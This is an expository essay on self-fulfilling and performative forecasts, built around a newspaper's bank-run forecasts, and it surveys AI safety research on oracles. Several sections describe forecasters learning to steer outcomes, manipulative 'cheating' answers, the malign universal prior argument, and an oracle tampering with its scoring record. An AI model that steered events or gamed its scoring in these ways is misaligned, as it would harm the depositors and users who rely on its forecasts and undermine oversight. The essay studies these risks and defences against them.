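The second term corrects for chance, so the average penalty equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. This removes the reward for predictable outcomes. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all have an average penalty of zero, and a forecast of 1 would have one of about 0.003.

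The method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and many more before the estimate is reliable, so it can't score a forecast of one election. It also assumes the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for banks in a panic, where one run can set off another. Where the method works, it makes the forecaster honest but gives it no incentive to prefer one of the three correct forecasts over another.

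### Learning without credit for influence

A forecaster can also become honest if its training never rewards it for changing the outcome. The newspaper's monthly retraining already works this way, because a new forecast can't affect last month's runs. Retraining leaves a forecast unchanged only if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what happens once it is published.

Many developers instead train a model in small steps, adjusting it after each batch of outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse training that treats each outcome as given when calculating the adjustment, so it uses the learning term in the formula for the rate of change and leaves out the steering term. At a forecast of 1, the newspaper's learning term is −0.22 and its steering term is +0.53. A forecaster who counts both terms has no reason to lower the forecast, but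 training with the learning term alone lowers it to 0.9.

Like retraining, this kind of training doesn't always converge. The 2023 paper proves convergence only for forecasts that start close enough to a fixed point where the response is weak. Choosing forecasts by live tests restores the steering term.

A result about regret leads to the same conclusion without assuming that the forecasts ever settle. In online learning, regret is the difference between a learner's score and what the best alternative would have scored. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the newspaper with a rival who sees each forecast, knows how readers will react, and is scored on the same outcomes. If the newspaper announces 1 every month, the rival can announce 0.946 and expect to score about 0.006 better each month, so the newspaper's regret keeps growing. They prove that, under some continuity and boundedness conditions,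 average regret falls to zero exactly when the average error does. The forecasts can keep jumping between fixed points as long as they are accurate.

The choice of comparison matters. If the rival's forecasts were scored as though readers had seen and acted on them, the newspaper would have to match the best score any forecast could get, so it would have to announce 1 to avoid regret.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the odds serve as a forecast, can weaken the incentive to steer by dividing influence among traders. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues use, each trader announces a probability and gets a score for it, while the public reacts only to an average weighted by the traders' capital. A trader with less weight gains proportionally less from steering. With 100 equal traders, each would announce a figure within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance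 of a bank run. A trader with most of the capital would have nearly the same incentive to steer as a lone forecaster.

The market result covers a single round in which everyone knows how the public will react. It describes what an equilibrium would look like but doesn't prove that one exists. It also assumes that traders act separately. A hundred traders who agreed to announce 1 together would have the influence of one large trader.

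### Honest forecasts of bad outcomes

None of these methods gives the forecaster a reason to pick one fixed point over another. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as a safety advantage, because the outcome depends on things like the starting forecast rather than on what is easiest to predict. How much this helps depositors depends on luck. If retraining leads the newspaper to forecast 0.9, there are only about five fewer runs per 100 banks than if it had tried to maximize its score. A market could also settle near any of the three forecasts, depending on what the traders expected of each other.

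Sometimes a false forecast would lead to a better outcome than any accurate one. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) studies groups whose members succeed only if enough of them cooperate. If one cooperator is never enough, a forecast that nobody will cooperate always comes true, because cooperating alone would be wasted effort. In some of the paper's networks, no accurate forecast leads to the greatest possible success. That outcome requires cooperation from someone who would do better by not cooperating, so if it were forecast, that person would not cooperate and the forecast would be wrong.

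A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum post that preceded the 2023 paper, suggests that a case with a unique fixed point is probably safer. That is reasonable for a predictor that reports fixed points, but uniqueness gives much less protection against a forecaster who maximizes a score. The event with only one correct forecast, 60%, was also the one whose probability the forecaster could raise to 96% to get a better score.

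Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to letting a system choose between fixed points, because whatever rule it uses to choose is "a lever it could learn to pull". Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead. The set must still be right if a reader narrows it and acts on the narrower version, and it must not contain probabilities that no such reading could bring about. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so a rule fixed in advance determines the answer.

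If the answer must be a range and readers' reactions meet a monotonicity condition, the range runs from the probability without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from that probability. If the newspaper printed nothing, 40% of banks would have runs, so its range is 10% to 40%. This leaves out 60% and 90%, although both would come true if announced. Heitzig acknowledges that the smallest set can miss some fixed points and offers a variant that includes them all. Under that variant, the newspaper would have to print a range covering at least 10% to 90%, which treats the three forecasts alike but is too wide to help a depositor decide whether to withdraw their money.

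## Could a trained predictor learn to steer without being asked to?

The newspaper's highest-scoring forecast was 100%, which was false and would have led to runs at almost every bank. But a scoring rule only ranks forecasts, so a trained model will end up announcing 100% only if some step in its training or selection favours models whose forecasts change what happens.

### When does training give credit for influence?

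A sceptic can reply that developers could prevent this by letting nobody read a prediction until its outcome is known. The prediction then can't have affected the outcome, so no adjustment based on its score can reward influence.

Ordinary training on past data meets this test. A bank trains its credit model on loans that borrowers have already repaid or defaulted on, and developers train language models to predict the next word in existing text. In both cases, the outcome stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the steering term is zero.

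If a predictor instead learns from live forecasts, the training method matters. Suppose the newspaper publishes its forecasts, waits for the results and trains on them. Supervised training still leaves out the steering term, as the previous section explained. Reinforcement learning can reward steering, because it tries various answers and makes the ones that score well more likely. If a forecast of 100% causes a run, that forecast gets full credit for predicting it. Reinforcement learning would not reward steering on questions that were settled before training.

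Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, tested such credit in a small simulation. A model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user tended to choose the action whose predictions looked best. When training gave the model credit for its effect on the user's choice, its predictions became very accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all eight. The model was steering the user toward actions with predictable results, and the user's benefit levelled off early. Hudson then removed this credit from the training of a model that had already learned to steer, which is like switching to past data, and the steering decreased.

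The experiment supports the sceptic's reply, but Hudson lists four ways in which steering could still arise when nobody deliberately rewards it:

1. The model searches through possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score.
2. Something other than gradient descent (the usual method of small adjustments that reduce error) selects between models.
3. A model trained only on past data generalises in an unwanted way once its predictions can affect outcomes.
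4. Developers create powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradients.

### Searching for the best answer

A developer could deliberately add a search by writing a program that estimates how readers would react to each possible forecast and publishes the one with the best expected score. A model might also develop a search during training because searching helps with other problems. Training on past data wouldn't necessarily remove the search, because the honest forecast also scores highest when nobody can react to it.

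Armstrong, who co-wrote *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated several learners on a question whose answer depended on the prediction. Each prediction was a number between −5 and 5, and the penalty was the squared error. Two predictions, −2 and 4, matched the average outcome they led to, but outcomes varied much more after a prediction of 4.

One learner did not account for its own influence. Its first prediction was random, and after that it predicted the average of all outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times, for 10,000 steps each.

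| Result | Share of runs | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Settled at 4 | 69.3% | 16 |
| Stuck at −5, the bottom of the range | 30.7% | 9 |

A constant prediction of −2.5 would have had a penalty of only 0.25, but the learner never settled near there. Around −2, raising or lowering the prediction by one moves the average outcome by two, so small errors grow, as with the newspaper's forecast of 60%. Learners that started well above −2 drifted up to 4, and those that started well below it drifted down until they reached the limit. Numbers below −2 make up 30% of the range, close to the share of runs that got stuck.

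This learner didn't steer towards predictable outcomes. Most runs ended at the less predictable of the two fixed points, and the penalty was higher after the learner settled than in the early steps. Like the newspaper's monthly retraining, it could lead to harmful results without favouring any outcome.

Armstrong also simulated learners that first tried different answers and then kept the one with the lowest average penalty. With 11 whole numbers available, the learner settled on −2 or −3 about equally often, with a penalty of about 1. With 101 numbers, it found 2.5, where Armstrong had placed a "cheating" answer that gets a perfect score. This answer represents an output that hacks the system or tricks its users. Because Armstrong added it by hand, the simulation can't be used to estimate how common such answers are, but it does show why a learner that keeps whatever scores best can become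 more dangerous when it has more answers to try.

### Selecting between models

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection alone could produce steering, using small models that long predate today's AI forecasters. They called an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaved as though it weren't there, and looked for changes in training that would lead the learner to act on it.

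The main change was population-based training, which trains many models side by side. Every few steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of models from the best-performing fifth. Gradient descent trains each model as usual between replacements.

In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers at every step, with squared error as the penalty. Both numbers averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But whenever the model predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number was exactly zero at the next step instead of random.

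Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average penalty of 2 per step. Predicting just above 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the penalty but reduces the next step's penalty by 1, so doing it every time gives an average penalty of about 1.25. A model can therefore improve its score by making a worse prediction that makes the future easier to predict.

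With ordinary gradient descent, the models almost never learned to make their next task easier by predicting above 0.5, because each adjustment depended only on the current error. With population-based training, a large population and the same penalty, they often did. If random variation pushed one model's prediction above 0.5, its next task was easier, so it scored better than the other models and the selection step copied it.

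In another test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the learner half a point immediately but gained it a full point on the next move. Because training used only immediate reward, the learners should have learned never to cooperate. Population-based training again often produced cooperation, especially with larger populations and more frequent selection.

Cooperation sometimes appeared without any selection between models. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, led to persistent cooperation in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of the reward for cooperating therefore included a benefit that came from the previous move. Cooperation persisted only when the researchers gave the learner a particular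 starting position and a made-up first memory. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The model predicted which article a reader would click and put that article at the top. Seeing an article made that type of reader more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the models accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove some types of reader away faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of reader.

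The researchers had built these effects into the site, so readers changed under ordinary training too. Comparing models with the same accuracy gives better evidence of steering. Above 60% accuracy, readers changed more under population-based training than under ordinary training. Below 60%, they changed less, perhaps because weaker models couldn't exploit the incentive.

To remedy this, the researchers rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the next learner got the benefit of the previous one's influence. This brought unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in the two simple tests, although with small populations and very frequent selection the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't help on the news site, where the copies drifted apart and needed different predictions.

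This can matter even if few developers of forecasting systems use population-based training. Hudson also counts economic competition as a form of selection. Suppose two companies each publish bank forecasts in a different city, and one tends to announce extreme probabilities that depositors then bring about. That company will have the better record, and its methods will spread as clients choose it for that record. This would happen even if both companies trained their models entirely on past data.

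There is little direct evidence about steering in language models. The nearest result is in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which asked language models to predict how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to pushback. The models' predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Training a model on its own record taught it some narrow self-predictions, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

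So training a model to make a prediction can change the outcome before anyone reads the prediction. But this was a study of self-knowledge, and a change in behaviour counts as steering only if training favours it because it makes the behaviour easier to predict.

### What past data leave undecided

The sceptic's reply is about what training rewards, so it doesn't settle what a model will do in a situation that never came up in training. In a forum post about oracles, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out that past data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. Several rules can therefore fit the data equally well but give different answers once people start reading the predictions.

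These answers can differ widely in the newspaper example. Suppose the newspaper's developers train a model on bank records from before the newspaper published any forecasts. Every rule in the table would have given the same probabilities for those banks.

| Rule the model might have learned | Forecast once readers react |
|---|---|
| Report the chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast | 40% |
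| Report a probability that will match what happens after publication | 10%, 60% or 90% |
| Report whatever has the best expected score | 100% |

More past data of the same kind wouldn't help tell these rules apart or show whether a model treats each question separately. Rubi and Johannes describe a predictor that would give a worse answer now to get easier questions later. On past data its answers couldn't affect which question came next, so it would look like any other accurate predictor.

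They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They think consequence-blindness would be ideal for safety, but that it is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to make it more likely. They are more hopeful that ordinary training leads a model to consider one prediction at a time. Such a model could still choose between 10% and 90% for the bank run, because both are possible answers to the question it is considering.

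There is also a reason to expect honest reporting. As Rubi and Johannes note, a model has to estimate probabilities whether it reports them honestly or uses them to maximise its score. Maximising the score takes a further calculation, which makes no difference on past data, so if training tends to find simpler rules, it should tend to find honest reporting. But an honest model wouldn't necessarily be consequence-blind, and this argument doesn't show which of the three accurate forecasts it would print.

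Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that if developers know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, it could behave in any way at all in unfamiliar situations. Training might have produced a collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world or even an agent seeking power. But they also argue that because prediction is so simple, it should be easier to get a model to adopt it as an objective than any other objective they know of.

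Simplicity may matter less in very capable systems. A system that is good at solving many kinds of problem already decides what to pay attention to and which calculations are worth doing to improve its predictions. Using its influence over readers could be a natural extension of the same ability. However, a model just beginning to develop this habit would sometimes mistake a question that was already settled for one whose outcome it could still influence, and give a distorted answer. This would make it less accurate, so training would weaken the habit. That protection fails if the model can reliably tell the two kinds of question apart.

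Developers could look for the difference by asking a model the same question twice, once saying that the answer will stay secret and once saying that readers will see it. A changed answer wouldn't by itself be evidence of steering, because an honest forecaster who expected readers to react would also move from 40% to one of the three forecasts that come true. Developers would need to know roughly how readers respond before they could recognise an answer of 100% as steering.

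### Programs that want to be believed

Hudson leaves the fourth pathway open-ended, naming no particular alternative to gradients. A well-known argument concerns an idealised predictor that doesn't use them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes this predictor as an attempt to define universal methods of prediction using computability. It combines the weighted predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far. Each additional bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and these starting weights are called the "universal prior".

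*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of how people might use such a predictor. Someone will spend a year thinking in a sealed room and then write down their conclusions. Instead of waiting, other people use the predictor to forecast what that person will write, and act on the forecast.

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the answer might not be safe to act on. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent life could evolve in them. The inhabitants might work out that somebody elsewhere is using their universe as a hypothesis for making predictions. If they cared about what happened there, they could try to produce the right data until they gained influence, then false data just before an important decision. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, summarizes the argument in three steps: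 many of the programs will contain agents with preferences, the agents will try to influence the prior, and they will succeed.

For this to work, the program that simulates the inhabitants' universe has to outweigh the honest program in the universal prior. An honest program that predicts a camera's output must specify the laws of physics and also which camera it is, out of everything in the universe. The inhabitants could instead look for places where people use the universal prior to make important decisions, and aim their output at those. Their program wouldn't need to specify the camera, because they would work out which one to target themselves.

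Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest program is 500 bits long and the manipulative one is 480. If only one such civilisation in 1,000 made the attempt, that would add about 10 bits, for a total of 490. The manipulative program would still be 10 bits shorter than the honest one, so it would have about 1,000 times the weight.

In this argument, the predictor's weights depend only on simplicity and fit to the data, so nobody has rewarded it for steering. The agents inside its hypotheses still have a reason to interfere, but only because people with a lot at stake rely on its forecasts.

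One objection is that nobody can build this predictor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that no scientist or AI system could use the universal prior, because it is uncomputable. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, which is roughly a choice of programming language. The 10-bit advantage in the example might therefore disappear in another language.

The forum post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that practical predictors must favour fast programs, and simulating a universe until civilisations appear is extremely slow. It also argues that the simulated inhabitants couldn't compute the prior they were trying to influence. A reply compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess how officials will weigh each expert's advice without building a copy of the government. The post's author answers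 that an approximation can behave quite differently from the ideal, however close it is. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about real systems from the ideal one, but it doesn't show that practical predictors are safe.

The inhabitants would also have trouble knowing which part of their universe the program was reading out as its prediction. Defenders of the argument suggest the inhabitants could send the same message through many likely channels with little effort. Any estimate of how often that would work depends on guesses about civilisations nobody has observed.

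In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes being partly persuaded by the argument after long doubting it. Solomonoff induction doesn't initially assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It may therefore assign low probability to its data coming from a computer's sensors, and give significant weight to some strange explanations that people would dismiss. But Wyeth also lists what the manipulators would need. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for many simulations, and they must care a great deal about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time an expected intervention fails to happen. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

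A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a computable version that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Its total error can exceed that of any program in the set by at most that program's length in bits. Another commenter objects that this limits the amount of extra error but not when it occurs. Giving a probability of one in 1,000 to something that then happens adds about 10 bits of error, so if the best program is 500 bits long, the limit allows around 50 such mistakes, and they could all affect important decisions.

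## How much do people now rely on AI forecasters?

The AI forecasters on sale in late 2026 are mostly language models that search the news and then output a probability. They are far more ordinary than a predictor that weighs every possible program. Over about a year, they have become roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters, but there is much less evidence about how people use their forecasts.

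### Level with the best people

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an online contest about current events that is open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). NDTV quoted Ben Shindel, a professional forecaster who finished behind several bots in 2025, as saying that the best bot had ranked around 30th a year earlier.

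*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is tiny compared with how much scores varied between questions (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports similar results from ForecastBench, a benchmark on which answering 50% to everything scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, a typical superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) 68.9, and an ordinary person 62.8. Harford warns that the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions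 in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, concludes in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two are probably level. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it describes its sample as small. It also cites the large margin by which Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten the bots, but that margin had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026.

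AI forecasters may owe some of their accuracy to prediction markets. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that many test questions come from these markets, so a system that finds the right web page can copy the crowd's probability. In an example from *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), an AI agent finds a high price for "yes" on the prediction market Polymarket and explicitly uses it in its forecast. Using market prices is a reasonable way to forecast, but if traders also follow AI forecasts, the market and the AI can each appear to confirm the other's mistake.

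### From a question to a probability

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes the system built by Mantic, a British forecasting start-up. Research agents first collect information. For a question about whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they would look for military movements, statements by President Trump and news of the Venezuelan economy. A language model then reads a summary of this research and sets out several scenarios, each with a weight and a range of dates on which the event might happen. Combining the weighted scenarios gives the probability that the event happens before the deadline.

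Other systems rely more on comparing answers. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), several agents research the question separately, and a supervising agent looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. A final correction moves the combined probability further from 50%. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others, and that most winners combined several forecasts.

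Such forecasts are cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes to produce a forecast, which cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so the lower price of AI forecasts alone could lead people to consult forecasts on many more decisions.

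### Training on questions that already have answers

Mantic got its early tournament results with general-purpose language models that had no special training in forecasting. It has since used reinforcement learning to train a model on about 10,000 questions with known answers, covering events from August 2024 to December 2025. The model's knowledge cutoff was before August 2024, so its answers could not come from memorized outcomes.

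The model makes eight forecasts for each question, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. Here is how this works with four invented forecasts of an event that happened, where the reward is 1 minus the squared error.

| Forecast | Reward | Compared with the average of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| 60% | 0.84 | +0.14 |
| 80% | 0.96 | +0.26 |

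The event in this question happened, so training on it alone favours the highest forecast. Training on similar questions where the event didn't happen keeps the model from always forecasting high. Training raised the score of Mantic's model from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models it was tested against. A score of 0 means answering 50% every time, and 100 means perfect foresight.

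These practice forecasts could not influence the events they predicted, because those events were already over. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the outcomes are independent of the model. They trained their model on 5,120 past questions. A second language model, which never saw the forecasts, judged how each question had turned out. On a separate set of Metaculus questions, the average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search the web during training but filtered out anything published after each question's cut-off date.

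Earlier forecasts can still have influenced the outcomes of past questions. Mantic had been entering public tournaments since summer 2025, so its older system may have published forecasts of some events that the new model later trained on. If one of those forecasts had changed an event, the new model would have learned from the changed result, as the newspaper did each month. A bot's tournament entry is very unlikely to have influenced an attack on Venezuela, but a widely read forecast that a bank will collapse could affect whether it does.

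Developers are also starting to train on events as they happen. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) presents a system that makes forecasts, waits for the events to resolve, then updates its own parameters. The system also uses its failures to write harder questions. The reward depends only on whether the model gave the highest probability to the outcome that occurred, so this reward too is easier to earn on predictable events. Turtel and colleagues trained only on past events, but say they are exploring feedback from deployed systems.

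If people read the forecasts before the events resolve, comparing the forecasts within each group can mislead. Suppose a system considers forecasting a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run, and the newspaper publishes the 90% forecast. Runs then follow at 90% of banks, so the published forecast has an expected squared error of 0.09 and the unpublished one 0.73. Training would make the system more likely to forecast 90%, although the 10% forecast would have scored just as well if the newspaper had published it.

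### Who acts on the forecasts?

The largest documented audience for AI forecasts is the 38 million Indian farmers who received monsoon forecasts in 2025. In politics and business, most accounts of use come from the companies selling the forecasts. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) repeats the start-up's statement that its forecasts can help business and political leaders anticipate supply problems, geopolitical shocks and competitors' moves. That statement describes the customers Mantic wants, and is not evidence that a government or company changed a decision because of its forecasts.

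Some founders rely on their own systems to trade. One told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. But founders whose systems lost money had less reason to talk about it, so these stories are weak evidence of how well a typical buyer would do.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is difficult to get politicians to take forecasts seriously, and expects people who fund and work on AI safety to be more receptive. A minister may also need to know what a policy would change, not just what will happen. Several companies offer forecasts of a policy's effects, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such forecasts about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

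Laboratory experiments show that people can move a long way towards a computer's estimate. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same estimate and let them revise their guess. People who were told that the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those told that it came from other people. In another of the paper's experiments, national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made their answers less accurate.

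In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested a setup closer to today's use, giving 991 people forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One version of the assistant followed good forecasting practice, and the researchers instructed another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both made people's forecasts about a quarter more accurate than those of a control group, which had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. The good assistant had a clear advantage over the biased one only after the researchers excluded one unusual question, so people may not reliably notice when an assistant is biased.

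Neither experiment put participants' money at risk on a real decision, and both used far weaker systems than today's. Still, the 45% figure can be used to show roughly how much the size of a forecast's audience matters. Suppose depositors think there is a 60% chance of a run on their bank, and the true probability always equals their average belief. If they all read the same forecast and move their beliefs 45% of the way towards it, only a forecast of 60% would match the true probability. But a forecaster that maximised the quadratic score would announce 100%, raising the probability of a run to 78%. If only one depositor in 100 read the forecast, the same forecaster's prediction would be too high by less than 0.05 percentage points.

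### Bettors who want one answer

People who bet on events have a much more obvious reason to interfere. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. Fabian wrote that bettors pressed him to report debris from an interception instead, and that some threatened to kill him, but he refused to change the story.

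The missile had already landed, so these bettors were trying to change the record that would settle the bet. Someone who has bet on "no" gains only if the answer is "no", and a larger bet gives them more to gain. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy, by contrast, can gain from either result if its forecast matches it.

Once a company bets on its AI's forecasts, it has a financial interest in the result, as the bettors do, even if it trained the model entirely on past events. This doesn't by itself give the model a stake in the result. The model acquires one if the company keeps whichever version makes the most money and some versions make money by changing what happens. The founders describe profiting from predicting events, and none describes trying to influence one.

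### Today's forecasters and the four conditions

People clearly rely on some AI forecasts, such as those of the monsoon. If the founders' accounts are true, AI systems are also directing large bets. There is little public evidence that governments or big companies base important decisions on AI forecasts of politics or the economy, though companies have reasons to keep such use private.

People's reactions to a forecast can't change whether it rains, but they might change what happens to a bank or a company. The tournaments and training studies measured accuracy and did not test whether publishing a forecast changed the event, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by randomly choosing which of many similar forecasts to publish.

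When a forecaster has a small audience, it is unlikely that more than one possible forecast would come true if issued. Having several competing services may not reduce that chance further, because competitors often build on the same few language models. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make similar predictions, so customers of two different companies may get nearly the same number and react as if they had all consulted one forecaster.

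Current training mostly avoids the fourth condition. Selection avoids it less fully, because tournaments rank bots on live questions, traders judge them by profit, and customers can choose between them on either record. While these services have few readers, their forecasts can have almost no influence on the outcomes they are judged on, but that would change if one of them could affect a bank or an election.

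## Can an oracle be asked questions that its answer cannot affect?

Once a forecaster has enough readers to affect a bank, its users could ask questions whose answers don't depend on how they react, instead of asking how likely a run is. For example, they could ask how likely a run would be if nobody read the answer, or if the government guaranteed deposits. The answers are hard to score, because people usually do read forecasts, and we can only observe what happens under the deposit policy the government chooses.

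### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call a system that answers the first question a counterfactual oracle. It works in four steps:

1. The oracle receives a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit, and gives an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Call this event E, and suppose it happens 1% of the time.
3. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it.
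4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Only hidden answers earn anything, and a hidden answer can't affect F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given E, or what people should expect if nobody reads the answer.

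Suppose the newspaper used this design. Without a forecast, 40% of banks would have runs, so under the quadratic score a forecast of p has an expected reward of

0.01 × (0.52 − 2(p − 0.4)²)

A forecast of 40% scores 0.0052 on average, while a forecast of 100%, which scored best when readers could react, now scores −0.002. The oracle no longer gains by causing runs, because it gets nothing for a forecast that people read. For the same reason, it gains nothing from an answer that tricks its users into releasing it, provided it can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

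Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the predictions. When people did see them, each company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6, publishing a prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8, and only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

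### Hidden answers as training data

Wei Dai observes in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a counterfactual oracle is a familiar kind of machine learning. Developers keep training the model on a random sample of the live questions it answers, and hiding an answer means choosing that question for training. They must find the correct answers to the chosen questions independently, so that the model's output can't influence them.

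The random sample can separate rules that past data can't, such as reporting the chance of a run when no one sees the forecast and reporting a forecast that would come true if people saw it. If the model said 60% because it expected readers to react, it would be wrong about the hidden cases, where 40% of banks have runs, and training would correct it. Hudson lists four ways steering could arise without being rewarded, and the design helps most with this one, poor generalisation from past data.

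Dai quotes an argument by Paul Christiano that the sample gives a formal guarantee. The sample is drawn after the model answers, and the model can't predict the draw, so a model that behaves well in training must also behave well in use. This is convincing for a model's typical answers but less so for rare ones. Suppose a model gives one manipulative answer in every 1,000, and its developers hide 1% of answers. On average, 99 manipulative answers would reach readers before one was hidden.

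Hudson, in the discussion of *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, doubts that training only on cases where a prediction has no effect can create incentives that carry over to cases where it has one. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected to Dai that the score comes from a physical system, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Dai came to see this as a serious problem. One model might minimize its distance from the true answer and another its recorded error, and training can't distinguish them until the second finds a way to change the record.

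### A forecast for the wrong world

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, so even a perfect one can be wrong about what happens once the forecast is published. In Record and Pershing's epidemic model, an oracle might announce that 67% of people would be infected at the peak if nobody reacted. If people adjusted to that figure once, the peak would be 55%. An official deciding whether to warn the public needs the 67% figure, but a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare needs the 55% figure.

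Users also have to specify what people do when they have no forecast. In the earlier loan example, the oracle will answer 5% if the bank charges the low rate whenever the estimate is hidden, and 30% if it charges the high rate. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors try the treatment when they can't see the answer.

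*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version that needs no reward for each answer. The oracle predicts the next item in a series of observations, and whenever its operators hide a prediction, they add a special message to the series. They get a counterfactual answer by asking for the most likely next observation assuming that this message appears. They can also ask without that assumption and compare the two predictions to estimate how much publication matters. A large difference is a warning sign, but a small one doesn't prove safety. For example, if 60% of banks would have runs without a forecast, the newspaper's oracle could answer 60% both times, even though readers would react strongly to any other figure.

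Training can be slow, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. Mantic trained its model on about 10,000 past questions. If Mantic hid one answer in 100, it would need a million live questions to collect as many training cases. Developers could start with past data or hide answers more often. But each hidden answer leaves someone without a forecast, which could be dangerous if the question is about a hurricane.

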